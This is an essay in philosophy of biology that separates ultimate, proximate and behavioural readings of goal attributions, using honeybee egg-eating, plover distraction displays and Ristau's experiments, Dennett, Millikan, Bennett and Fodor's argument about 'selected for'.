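# Goals without representations: ultimate and proximate readings of what selection processes and other optimisers "want"

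## Two ways to read a sentence about a goal

Scientists often explain what a thing does by naming a goal, even when the thing doesn't plainly have one. Biologists write that a cactus protects itself with spines, economists that a firm seeks profit, and engineers that a controller tries to hold a temperature. This kind of explanation is called teleology, and philosophers since Aristotle have argued about when it is legitimate. One modern form of the question concerns optimisers, which are processes or systems, with or without minds, that reliably push outcomes towards higher values of some quantity. The question is whether an optimiser can act in order to bring something about if nothing inside it represents that outcome.

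Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses worker honeybees, which eat the eggs of their fellow workers. A biologist may say that they do this because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. The biologist could mean that egg-eating exists today because in earlier generations it led to the rearing of the queen's young in place of the workers'. That is a claim about history, and its truth does not depend on what goes on in the bee's head. Or the biologist could mean that some state inside the bee represents the rearing of the queen's young and causes the bee to eat the eggs. Okasha accepts the historical claim but rejects the one about the bee's head, because he thinks the nervous system is too simple, the behaviour is too rigid, and the bee is only acting on hormonal impulses. He cites no experiment for this and relies on a judgement of plausibility, though not a rash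 one.

### Selection, function and representation

The process behind the historical claim is natural selection. Members of a population differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, so variants that help their bearers reproduce become more common over the generations. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, defines natural selection as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations and calls it a mechanistic process. The definition doesn't mention foresight. Biologists measure success by fitness, an organism's expected number of offspring. A wider measure, inclusive fitness, also counts the organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are, and this measure explains the egg-eating. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so a worker is on average more closely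 related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. A worker therefore increases its inclusive fitness when it eats another worker's egg and leaves room for one of the queen's.

Here, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the example of the eye-blink reflex, which is an adaptation for protecting the eye because it exists as a result of protecting the eyes of ancestral organisms. They also call the human appendix an adaptation because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose, although people no longer need to digest cellulose. Since function depends on past selection, being useful now is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trait to be an adaptation.

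Functions and goals can differ even where no minds are involved. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. He takes a subtler case from the philosopher Larry Wright, that of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant, which looks like their goal. Wright thought they benefited from this by getting a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that they avoid predators. On either account, what the plankton follow is different from why following it benefited them.

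The claim about the bee's inner state requires the notion of representation. A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour because it stands for it. For example, a traveller's belief that the last train leaves at ten may be false, and she hurries to the station because of what the belief is about. Tree rings vary with the age of the tree, but they are not representations because they don't guide anything the tree does. The definition does not require consciousness. Cognitive scientists commonly posit representations in subsystems of an organism, and Okasha describes one simple way a represented goal could guide behaviour. The system compares the goal state it represents with its actual state, then changes the actual state to match.

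Clever-looking behaviour is weak evidence that an animal represents a goal. The hunting spider *Portia* appears to survey the ground carefully, then makes detours round obstacles to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way. Okasha reports experiments, described by the psychologist Louise Barrett, that found no plan behind this behaviour. The spider responds moment by moment to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this rule of thumb is enough to bring it to the prey.

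### Mayr's warbler and Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists call the two kinds of explanation proximate and ultimate. Others had drawn the distinction earlier, but it was an article by the zoologist Ernst Mayr that led most biologists to accept it. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and called them equally legitimate:

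- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- It has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The screech owl nesting next to it has not, and stays where it is.
- Its physiology responds to shortening days, and by late August it was ready to go.
- On that particular day a cold air mass came through with northerly winds.

The proximate causes of the flight are the bird's readiness, the day length and the cold weather, and the ultimate causes are the lack of winter food and the bird's inherited constitution. Mayr calls the latter ultimate because natural selection built them into the system over many thousands of generations. A proximate explanation therefore describes how a trait works now, and an ultimate explanation gives the reason the trait exists.

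He thought that biologists had done a good deal of needless arguing because they treated the two kinds of answer as rivals. His example was a passage by the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb replied that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole, which cannot live on land, makes its legs grow. The experiment is good evidence about what triggers the growth, but no evidence about why frogs evolved so that the thyroid triggers it, which is what the earlier writers were clumsily trying to explain.

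Mayr's scheme is somewhat untidy. He warns that "why?" may mean "how come?" or "what for?", and he assigns the evolutionary biologist only the historical "how come?". But his "ultimate" causes include both winter starvation, which he lists because migration helps the bird avoid it, and the bird's genes, which he lists because they are a product of its evolutionary history.

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), separated them two years later in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology*. He proposed asking of any behaviour what mechanism causes it, how it develops in the individual, what its survival value is, and how it evolved. Biologists usually count mechanism and development as proximate, and survival value and evolution as ultimate. For the honeybee, the questions are what triggers a worker to eat an egg, how a young bee comes to respond to that trigger,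 how egg-eating affects the worker's inclusive fitness, and in which lineage of bees the habit arose. The historical version of the sentence about the bee's goal involves both survival value and evolution, because it requires that egg-eating had the good effect and that this effect is part of why bees still do it.

### Three truth conditions

These distinctions give three candidates for what would make a sentence of the form "S does B in order to get E" true. One concerns the history of S, another concerns its inner workings, and the third commits the speaker to no claim about either.

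1. **Ultimate reading.** The sentence is true if and only if B exists because earlier instances of B brought about E, so that a selection process kept or multiplied B on account of E.
2. **Proximate reading.** The sentence is true if and only if a representation of E inside S guides B.
3. **Behavioural reading.** The sentence is true if and only if S's behaviour fits the pattern of an agent pursuing E, whatever its history or mechanism.

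The behavioural reading resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

None of these conditions guarantees another. *Portia* moves as if it were planning a route, but no representation of a route guides it. A man who makes up a limerick to amuse a friend has her amusement in mind, but no selection process favoured limericks because they amused her. On the ultimate reading, someone who blinks at a harmless puff of air does so to protect the eye, even though the blink protects it from nothing.

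The proximate reading is also much narrower than proximate explanation. Day length is a proximate cause of the warbler's flight, and a bird could respond to day length without representing the south, the winter or anything else as a goal. Similarly, someone who denies that a bee represents the queen's young can still explain the egg-eating by a different kind of mechanism.

The honeybee sentence is true on the ultimate reading if the usual evolutionary account is right, and false on the proximate reading if Okasha is right about bees. On the behavioural reading, its truth depends on what workers do as circumstances vary, for example on whether they still remove workers' eggs and spare the queen's when someone moves the eggs around.

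### The process and what it produces

In all these examples S is an organism, a product of selection. People also use the selection process itself as S, as when they say that evolution prefers one design to another. Mayr held that a bird starting its migration or an insect picking its host plant acts purposefully because it carries a program in its genes. But historical processes, he held, cannot act purposefully, and natural selection "is definitely not" purposive. Yet even he had written, a few paragraphs earlier, that natural selection "does its best" to favour genetic codes for behaviour that raises fitness.

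Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* makes a similar division. According to Robert A. Wilson's review, the book calls talk of the products of selection as agents "type 1" and talk of the process as an agent "type 2", and it finds type 1 talk mostly well grounded and type 2 talk prone to over-reach. The truth conditions above help to explain why. Selection among bees can make the ultimate reading true of a bee. For that reading to be true of natural selection, some earlier selection process would have had to keep natural selection and discard its rivals because of what natural selection achieved, and evolutionary theory includes no such process. Natural selection also has no obvious place for a state that represents a future organism. If a goal sentence about the process is ever true, it is probably true only on the behavioural reading.

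Mayr's notion of the individual's purposiveness also differs slightly from the proximate reading. By a program he meant a code of information in the DNA, and he compared the animal to a computer that responds appropriately to its inputs. Okasha regards the program as at best a metaphor, since gene expression often depends on triggers in the environment. He suggests that an inner representation of the end-state is a better candidate for what goal-directed processes share, though he is not sure that all of them have one. A tadpole turning into a frog would count as goal-directed on this view only if something in its genome represented the frog, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether genes represent anything.

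### True, useful or projected

Okasha lists three possible verdicts on a sentence about a goal in his subtitle. The sentence may state an objective fact, it may be false but a valuable heuristic, or it may be an anthropomorphic mistake, in which people project their own kind of mind onto something that lacks one.

Some biologists defend talk of purpose as literally true. Ayala calls teleological explanations in biology both acceptable and indispensable. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, holds that Darwin's theory explains what adaptations are for, and that knowing this helps biologists derive testable predictions. Both defend a claim about function, which is the ultimate reading. Wilson attributes a far bolder view, called Literalism, to the philosopher Carrie Figdor. On this view, nonhuman agents, down to single neurons, literally have the psychological states that scientists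 ascribe to them. Studying natural selection cannot show that Figdor's claim follows from Gardner's.

The case for projection starts from psychological studies, many of which suggest that people see intention and purpose where there is none, even from an early age. Okasha raises the possibility that a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells have nothing in common except that they look to human observers as if someone were aiming at something. He doesn't think this discredits every sentence about a goal. If inner representations cause much of human behaviour, then common ancestry and similar nervous systems give some reason to expect them in other animals. But he thinks it is plainly a mistake to explain the detours of the spider *Portia* by beliefs and desires, and that people who do so stop looking for the rule behind them.

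The remaining sentences are false but still useful. Okasha puts the honeybee's "want" in this group, and his reason for keeping it is more interesting than the usual one, convenience. Biologists assign functions to individual traits, but they ascribe wants to whole organisms. Ascribing a want presupposes what he calls unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits evolved as contributions to one overall goal. This is roughly true of most organisms most of the time, and a list of separate functions would not show it. Wilson finds this answer incomplete because it doesn't explain why biologists use psychological words when the facts that support the metaphor are biological and usually not psychological. He suggests that likening a creature to a human agent makes its causal role easier to see.

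How to read a sentence about a goal depends a good deal on its verb. "Workers eat eggs in order to have the queen's young reared" can be literally true because of the bees' history. "Workers want the queen's young reared" uses a word for a state of mind, and a speaker who knows only the history is using it as a metaphor. If he then looks for the wanting in the bee's brain, he has made the mistake of projection. Nearly the same remark can thus be a literal truth, a metaphor or a projection, and it seems pointless to argue about which it is before settling on a reading.

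### A person who helps a stranger

Readers are unlikely to take a sentence about what bees want literally. Such sentences are harder to interpret when the creature certainly has representations and we have to decide which of its goals is the real one.

A woman stops to change a flat tyre for a stranded stranger. Suppose that people are disposed to give such help because, in ancestral groups, those who gave it earned favours and a good reputation and so left more children. This is one of several hypotheses. On the ultimate reading, she helps in order to further her own reproduction, and some people would call her help selfish for that reason. Suppose also that she is moved by the man's trouble, wants to see him safely home, and never expects to meet him again. On the proximate reading, she helps in order to get him home, and we would ordinarily call her kind. Both sentences about her goal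 are true, and they don't conflict because they name different goals.

A cynic who insists that she is really selfish needs evidence that a representation of the benefit to herself, conscious or not, guides what she does. One example would be evidence that she drives past when nobody could see her or return the favour. The hypothesis about ancestral groups supplies no such evidence, because selection for the benefits of helping could have produced people with a plain concern for others. Her warm feelings also do not show that the disposition evolved for the good of strangers, or that it left the ancestral helpers worse off on balance.

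This confusion also occurs in research. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences*, complain that writers on human behaviour have mixed up the two kinds of explanation, and they single out work on the evolution of cooperation, on transmitted culture and on epigenetics (changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence as it was). For example, a researcher asked why people cooperate with strangers might answer that they have a taste for fairness and a readiness to punish cheats. That may be an excellent account of how cooperation works, but being fair and punishing cheats both have disadvantages for the person who does them, so it doesn't explain why people evolved these dispositions.

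In *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992), J. S. Kennedy had found the confusion in behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction. Researchers there can slide from function to mechanism, so that a phrase that began as shorthand for what selection favoured comes to be treated as the cause of what the animal does. Okasha reports that Kennedy regarded all attribution of conscious mental states to nonhuman animals as anthropomorphic and unwarranted by the data. One can accept his warning without going that far, because other evidence might show that an animal has a want matching the function of its behaviour, even though the function alone does not.

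### When behaviour steers selection

Critics of the neat division between proximate and ultimate causes object mainly to its account of how the causes are connected. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, argue that bird migration was a convenient example because causation runs one way, from the environment to the bird. A warbler's flight doesn't change the seasons. In many other cases, the behaviour and development of organisms help to produce the selection that acts on them. Peacocks have their tails because peahens prefer them. Each hen's preference is a proximate cause, shaped by both inheritance and experience, and the preference evolves along with the tail. Earthworms alter the structure and chemistry of soil, and the soil that ancestral worms made has affected selection on the organs their descendants use to balance water. People who planted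 crops created selection for genes that help them digest starch.

Laland and colleagues also discuss human cooperation. West and two co-authors had accused economists and anthropologists such as Ernst Fehr, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson of confusing how-questions with why-questions, because they included teaching, imitation and punishment in evolutionary explanations. Laland and colleagues reply that this is not necessarily a confusion, because if teaching and punishment change which behaviours are advantageous, they help explain why the behaviour evolved. They add that Tinbergen's four questions do not settle the matter, because the answers depend on one another and cultural change can count as development or evolution depending on one's point of view.

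Laland and colleagues keep the two questions separate. They accept Mayr's claim that proximate and ultimate explanations are not rivals, but reject his claim that ultimate explanations must not mention proximate processes. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, repeat that the distinction still has explanatory value. Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Mayr's critics rely on the distinction to make their own points, and that existing theory already accounted for the feedback they describe. Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, defines an ultimate explanation as one that gives a trait's adaptive rationale, and a proximate explanation as one that gives its mechanism. He objects that Laland's group counts every process in a lineage's past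 as ultimate, so that even random drift, the chance fluctuation of gene frequencies, qualifies as an ultimate explanation.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, and the definition of the ultimate reading above follows Gardner's usage, because a trait that spread by drift did not spread because of anything it achieved. The critics seem right that the causes interact, but the two readings remain distinct. For example, the sentence "a peacock displays in order to win mates" is true on the ultimate reading if earlier displays won matings and displaying persists for that reason. Peahens' preferences help explain why those displays won matings. What the peacock represents while he displays is a separate question, which one could answer only by studying the peacock.

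With people, the history may involve representations at every stage. Perhaps neighbours rewarded those who helped because they wanted helpers near them, and parents taught their children to help. The selection process might then be cultural, with helping spreading by imitation and teaching rather than through the number of children that helpers left. Laland and colleagues note that many students of culture offer cultural selection as a competing ultimate explanation of human behaviour. The driver's kindness would then exist because of what many other people once wanted from their neighbours, though she herself might want only that the man get home.

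## A bird that feigns a broken wing

Unlike the driver who stops for a stranger, a plover can't tell us what it wanted, and one of its habits looks so much like a deliberate trick that biologists and philosophers have long argued about what, if anything, the bird is after. Plovers are small shorebirds that lay their eggs on open ground. When a predator comes near, a parent may leave the nest and flutter away along the ground, dragging a wing as though it were broken and sometimes calling raucously. A fox that chases the parent moves away from the eggs, and the parent, which can fly normally, then escapes. Biologists call this a distraction display. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes another kind, the "rodent run" of the purple sandpiper, in which the bird drags its wings and looks like a small mammal running.

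### Reasoning that nobody went through

Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, used the display to ask what a bird would need to be a real deceiver. He wrote out the reasoning as a speech by the bird. The bird reasons that it can't protect its chicks if the predator finds them, and that the predator will soon find them unless it is distracted. The predator would chase the parent instead, but only if it thought it had a reasonable chance of a catch. It would think so if it saw evidence that the parent couldn't fly, and feigning a broken wing would supply that evidence.

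A bird that reasoned like this would have beliefs about what the predator wants and a plan for changing what the predator believes. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons this way. He offered a more realistic speech, in which the bird sees a predator and feels a tremendous urge to do a silly dance. On what he called the killjoy interpretation, the display is only an automatic response.

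Dennett held that even if the killjoy is right, the longer speech would still explain why the display exists. Birds perform it when predators approach because it drew predators away from the young of earlier birds, and the speech sets out why it worked. He called such reasoning a free-floating rationale, a reason for the display that neither the bird nor its ancestors ever thought of. When he asked who did recognise it, he answered "Mother Nature" and then "nobody". Moths, likewise, have spots resembling eyes because the spots deceive and frighten birds, though no moth ever worked this out. Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, quotes a later essay in which Dennett compares such reasons to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before any physicist thought of the idea.

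A free-floating rationale is thus a detailed version of the ultimate reading. On that reading, "The plover drags its wing in order to fool the fox" is true if the habit persists because it fools foxes. Dennett was still willing to call the behaviour deceptive for this reason, but he no longer gave the individual bird credit for it.

### Three stances and a missing line

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker, or natural selection, built it to do. Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* gives the example of a smoke alarm, which we can expect to sound in smoke without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. A physiologist might predict a plover's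 display from its nerves and muscles, an evolutionary biologist from the job the display evolved to do, and a birdwatcher from the thought that the parent wants the fox gone.

Within the intentional stance, Dennett distinguishes several levels. At zero order, the bird has no relevant mental states and responds to a stimulus. At first order, it wants the intruder to go away. At second order, it wants the intruder to believe that its wing is broken. The long speech requires at least the second order, but a bird could have a goal with only the first.

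Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, also denies that a sharp line divides systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that merely behave as if they did. He argues that all systems, human or otherwise, only approximate, more or less closely, the ideal of an agent that does what is appropriate because it is appropriate, just as no real bearing is quite frictionless. Some engineers adopt whatever solution occurs to them, while others have brilliant insight into the reasons for a design, but he sees no degree of cleverness at which real understanding begins.

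Okasha thinks this may well be true, but he points out that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side. He adds that no experiment on behaviour could detect a difference between wanting something and behaving in every respect as if one wanted it, even if a real difference existed. That is correct, but a plover with a fixed reflex may behave differently from a plover that wants the intruder gone, and observers can look for such differences in the field.

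### Ristau's experiments

The psychologist Carolyn Ristau studied injury feigning in piping plovers after hearing Dennett remark at a workshop that injury-feigning birds were only producing innate responses. Many scientists then regarded the display as a fixed pattern of movement, or as a kind of convulsion in a bird torn between fleeing and attacking, and thought the bird moved in random directions. Ristau published her experiments in 1991. Ristau (1993), in *Cognitive Ethology*, gives her three criteria for purposive behaviour. The bird should usually move in a direction that would lead an intruder away from the nest, watch whether the intruder is following, and change its behaviour if the intruder is not.

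People played the intruders because a remote-controlled stuffed raccoon had technical trouble on the beach. The intruder walked near the eggs or chicks, sometimes following a displaying bird, while an observer filmed from a distance.

In almost every case, an intruder who followed the bird would have ended up further from the young. After noticing an intruder, the birds walked or flew to a new place before displaying. All 13 that flew landed closer to the intruder than they had been, which would be odd if they were fleeing. In 44 of the 45 cases Ristau studied in detail, the bird displayed in front of the intruder. During the display, it often turned its head sharply to look back at her over its shoulder.

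When the intruder didn't follow, the bird stopped displaying and came back towards her in 17 of 31 cases, and in 9 it kept displaying or displayed more vigorously. In the 5 cases in which she did follow, it never came back towards her. The sample is small, but the contrast is what one would expect if the bird were trying to be followed. In one series, plovers displayed in only 40% of direct approaches to the nest and otherwise often crouched silently or watched, so the display was not automatic. Byrkjedal saw something similar in lesser golden-plovers in Manitoba, some of which flew or ran to a spot between a person and the nest before they displayed.

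Ristau concluded that the plovers were trying to lead the intruder away. She placed their behaviour somewhere on a long continuum between reflexes and fully conscious, human-like planning.

Her results are strong evidence against random convulsions, and they show that the sentence about the bird's goal is true, within limits, on the behavioural reading. They are weaker evidence for the proximate reading, which requires a state inside the bird that represents the intruder being away from the young. The bird might instead follow a few rules: it gets in front of the intruder, flutters away from the nest, and goes back to start again if the gap between them widens. It would have to keep track of the intruder and the nest, but it would not need to represent the outcome. The detours of the spider *Portia* turned out to have a similar explanation.

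The experiments also give some reason to doubt the second-order version. A plover returning to an intruder who has ignored it walks or flies normally, in plain view, which it couldn't do with a broken wing. A bird managing the intruder's beliefs about its wing ought to be more careful. Ristau has also found this puzzling, though she thinks other experiments support the second-order version. Veit (2025), in *Pathological complexity and the function of consciousness in nature part 2*, summarises them as suggesting that plovers are sensitive to where an intruder is looking and may be able to take its perspective. Plovers stayed off the nest longer when a passer-by gazed towards the dunes where they nested than when she gazed out to sea. But someone who gazes out to sea also turns her head and body, so the birds may just be responding to a figure that faces them.

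### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Dennett's talk of stances made it too easy to credit things with beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter rule, which he calls the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. His example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover all the cases, so adding that the creature wants food explains nothing more. An animal that runs, swims, climbs or digs, on the evidence of various smells and sounds, passes the test, because its surroundings are alike in that each lets it do something to get food, and its movements are alike in that they tend to get it food. A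 thermostat fails the test, and Bennett thinks this is why people object when Dennett says that it wants the room warmer.

Ristau's plovers meet this standard fairly well. Flying towards an intruder, fluttering away from her and flapping harder are different movements, but they belong together because each tends to draw her away from the young. The killdeer, a close relative, uses an even more different tactic against cows, which don't eat eggs but may tread on them. It stays put, then suddenly flies at the cow's face, making the cow veer off. Getting the cow to follow it wouldn't help, so if both tactics serve one goal, that goal is for the intruder to go elsewhere.

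Dennett replied that theorists can disagree over whether a concept unifies an animal's behaviour or is just inflated shorthand for a list of automatic responses. The killdeer illustrates his point, since selection could have given the species one routine for foxes and another for cattle. Bennett's rule would help most if a bird responded to a new kind of problem with a tactic it had neither inherited nor practised. Ristau saw one plover, which had already lost part of a clutch, fly just ahead of a dog and lead it into the sea, then circle back to the nest. Flying in front of a predator may be another inherited routine, although this case looks inventive. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, warns that nobody can interpret single episodes, because it takes a whole class of cases to show what an animal is responding to.

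### Where the display evolved

In a 2022 comparative study, de Framond and colleagues found the broken-wing display in 285 species from 52 families, which suggests that it evolved many times. Species that live at higher latitudes are more likely to have it, possibly because long summer days there favour predators that hunt by daylight, the ones that birds usually perform for. Davis notes in *Evolution of Distraction Display Behavior in Birds* that distraction displays are most common among ground nesters, and that most birds that nest in burrows or cavities do not perform them.

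Simpler displays show how selection might have built up the elaborate one by degrees. In Audubon's *Injury or Illusion*, the ornithologist Paul Smith describes a continuum from birds that merely call to catch an attacker's attention to the most complicated displays, which include the broken-wing display. The old idea that the display is a convulsion could even be right about its first versions. A bird that floundered when torn between fleeing and attacking might have drawn predators off by accident, and selection could then have refined the behaviour.

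This evidence supports the ultimate reading, because the display is most common where luring predators away would help the birds' young survive. It provides almost no support for or against the proximate reading, because plovers with a fixed reflex and plovers with a represented goal could have evolved at the same latitudes, on the same open ground and under pressure from the same foxes. Evidence about what controls the display has to come from the birds' behaviour, such as a bird returning to an intruder who has ignored it. Conversely, Ristau's results alone don't show that the display evolved because it lured predators, since an animal can pursue a goal that selection never favoured.

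### Millikan's reversal

Dennett holds that we work out what natural selection "designed" by interpreting it much as we interpret people, so the answer is always partly open to interpretation. The philosopher Ruth Millikan reverses this order and bases the intentional stance on the design stance. She thinks that when we ascribe beliefs and desires to an animal, we are making our best guess about what certain kinds of natural design have produced.

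Millikan starts from the fact that someone who takes the intentional stance assumes nothing about the creature's mechanism or history. They can only reason that most of what the creature has done fits the pattern of a rational agent, so what it does next probably will too. Millikan sees two problems with this reasoning. The first is that it doesn't explain anything. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays and Johnny is one of them, then Johnny was born on a weekday, but we still don't know why.

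The other problem is that the prediction seems to have no basis. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the hidden part to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map, and not if you thought someone had spilled the ink. Philosophers call a pattern projectible when the instances we have seen give us reason to expect more. Millikan claims that rational-looking behaviour is projectible only if natural selection, or something it produced, shaped the creature to behave that way. When we see enough apt behaviour, we infer design and therefore expect the aptness to continue. She says we would be foolish to expect more of it if we knew that it had come about by sheer accident.

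Selection explains why we can use Ristau's 45 plover displays to predict the next one. Parents whose displays led foxes to their chicks would have left fewer descendants, so it is reasonable to expect the next display to lead away from the nest.

Bennett accepts part of this. He admits that his earlier account left out what entitles us to predict that an animal which has run, swum and climbed for food will now dig for it. He says that either evolution or individual learning can justify that prediction. Piping plovers do learn. After a person had walked up to the nest and hovered over it, usually about twice, the birds became more agitated when she passed at a distance than when a differently dressed person did. But Bennett denies that we need evolution to say what an animal believes or wants. He argues that this depends on how the animal behaves, or would behave, in various surroundings,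 and that people ascribed beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

This last point weakens Millikan's argument less than it may seem to. People can rely on an animal being well designed without knowing what designed it, and many of them credited a creator. A better objection is that a biologist who had traced every nerve in a plover could predict its next display even if the bird had no ancestors. Millikan's argument seems right about people who have only watched the bird, and that includes nearly everyone who ascribes wants to plovers.

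The argument doesn't imply that every well-designed creature has goals of its own. Millikan remarks that it is very smart for tortoises to grow shells and pull in their heads, but tortoises themselves are not very smart. She calls animals rational only if they can respond to the same immediate situation in different, reliably helpful ways depending on the wider context. A plover that responds differently depending on whether an intruder follows it is more flexible than a tortoise, though perhaps not by much.

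Millikan also thinks that Dennett brings too much psychology into biology. He had argued that without intentional language, biologists would miss the patterns that let them make predictions. Millikan agrees that biologists need to speak of functions and purposes, but she thinks they don't need to speak of beliefs or deliberate reasoning, because nothing in natural selection resembles a belief or an inference. She thinks a biologist can say that selection favoured the display because it lured predators away, without including the speech.

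### Whether the rationale adds anything

In *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), William Benzon calls the free-floating rationale redundant and would drop it altogether. Once a biologist has described how parents, chicks and predators interact, and worked out the advantages and disadvantages of what each of them does, he sees nothing left for the rationale to explain. He grants that imagined speeches are useful, and suggests this is because they let us apply mental abilities that evolved for dealing with other people.

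The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) defends Dennett with the example of ants that carry their dead out of the nest. The ants have no idea of death or hygiene and react only to oleic acid, which corpses give off as they decay. One could trace the causes of each removal, from the acid to the ant's legs, and still miss the fact that if corpses gave off some other chemical, ants would probably have evolved to react to that instead. The rationale, that removing corpses from the nest benefits the ants, covers both cases. A commenter fairly objected that the ants might equally have evolved a quite different solution, which limits how much one can predict from the rationale.

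I think Benzon is right that the rationale is not a further cause, but it explains more than a list of causes could. A record of every meeting between a plover and a fox would not show what would have happened if the foxes had hunted in the dark. An account of what selection favoured, and why, helps us work that out, and Benzon's own adaptive explanation is such an account. The free-floating rationale is the same explanation written out as reasoning, so someone who has the explanation does not need to treat the rationale as an additional thing in the world.

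Setting out the plover's display as reasoning is useful because each premise is a condition that may fail. Dennett used this approach to predict that moths hunted by bats rather than birds won't have eye spots, since the spots wouldn't fool bats. The premises of the plover's speech suggest that displays should be rarer where predators hunt in the dark, or where parents can hide or defend their nests. The link with latitude fits the prediction about darkness, although de Framond and colleagues didn't find some of the links with habitat that they had expected. Dennett concedes that selection never guarantees the best solution, and that we often see the rationale only in hindsight. Another premise, that the intruder would like to eat the parent, is false of cows, and killdeers rarely feign injury to them.

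## What a frog's tongue-snap was selected for

A plover's display has many effects, such as fooling foxes and tiring the bird. The ultimate reading requires a fact about which of these effects the display was selected for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot provide such a fact, and his usual example was a frog.

Frogs snap their tongues at flies. They also snap at other small, dark, moving things, including BB pellets (metal air-gun shot). Frogs evolved in places without pellets, where nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, so a frog that snapped at all such things caught as many flies as one that snapped only at flies.

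"The frog aims at flies" and "the frog aims at small dark things" still differ in meaning, because only the first implies that the frog makes a mistake when it swallows a pellet. If the frog aims at small dark things, it gets what it was after, although the pellet does it no good.

Most sentences stay true when we swap one term for another that refers to the same thing. If a frog swallowed a fly, and that fly was the largest insect on the pond, then the frog swallowed the largest insect on the pond. But in a sentence about beliefs or aims, the swap can make the sentence false. Someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, although the two are one planet. Philosophers call a place in a sentence where this can happen an intensional context. "Intensional" with an "s" is different from "intentional" with a "t", which describes states that are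 about something, such as beliefs and desires.

### Granny's zinnias

Fodor's first target was teleosemantics, a family of theories that derive what a mental state is about from what selection shaped it to do. In a simple version, a signal in the frog's brain means "fly" because the mechanism that produces it was selected for detecting flies. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, explains that such a theory is attractive because it might show in purely physical terms how a clump of matter like a brain can be about anything. He also quotes Fodor's early objection, from a 1990 book. A frog eats the same number of flies whether we call its prey flies or black dots, and Fodor wrote that Darwin doesn't care "what description you eat them under".

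Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* based both purpose in nature and the content of thoughts on evolutionary adaptation. Fodor (1996), in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, replied that the intentionality of minds is a quite different matter. By *Against Darwinism* (2008), he had decided that the trouble lay in the phrase "selected for", which biologists apply to wings and livers as well as to minds. His argument has six steps.

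1. To explain why creatures have a trait, the theory of natural selection must say what was selected for, and "selected for" is an intensional context. If you select elephants, and elephants live in Africa, you select things that live in Africa. But elephants selected for their big ears need not have been selected for living in Africa, even if all and only the animals with big ears lived there.
2. When two traits always occur together, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on what would have happened if they had come apart. Frogs were selected for snapping at flies only if snapping would not have paid where the small dark things were mostly pellets. Philosophers call such claims about what would have happened counterfactuals.
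3. Something has to make the counterfactual true. Fodor could think of only two candidates, the intentions of whoever does the selecting and a law of nature that connects the trait with success.
4. Natural selection has no intentions.
5. There are very probably no laws of selection.
6. So nothing settles which of the two traits was selected for, and there very likely isn't any such thing as selection for a trait.

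Fodor's example of a selector with intentions is Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but Granny selects for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. If zinnias with stunted roots began to sell better, she would pick those. But nobody has anything in mind when a heron eats one frog and misses another. Fodor says that people who write about Mother Nature's preferences are describing a fiction, and that fictions can't select things. He asks why nobody explains falling objects by the preferences of a Granny Gravity.

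Fodor rejects laws because the value of a trait depends heavily on circumstances. Green colouring may help an animal on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from possible mates. Neither big nor small animals are generally better off, and there are plenty of both. Fodor thinks that good evolutionary explanations are historical narratives, like the claim that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for cavalry. That explanation may well be true, but no law connects mud with lost battles, and historians could have found a plausible story whoever had won.

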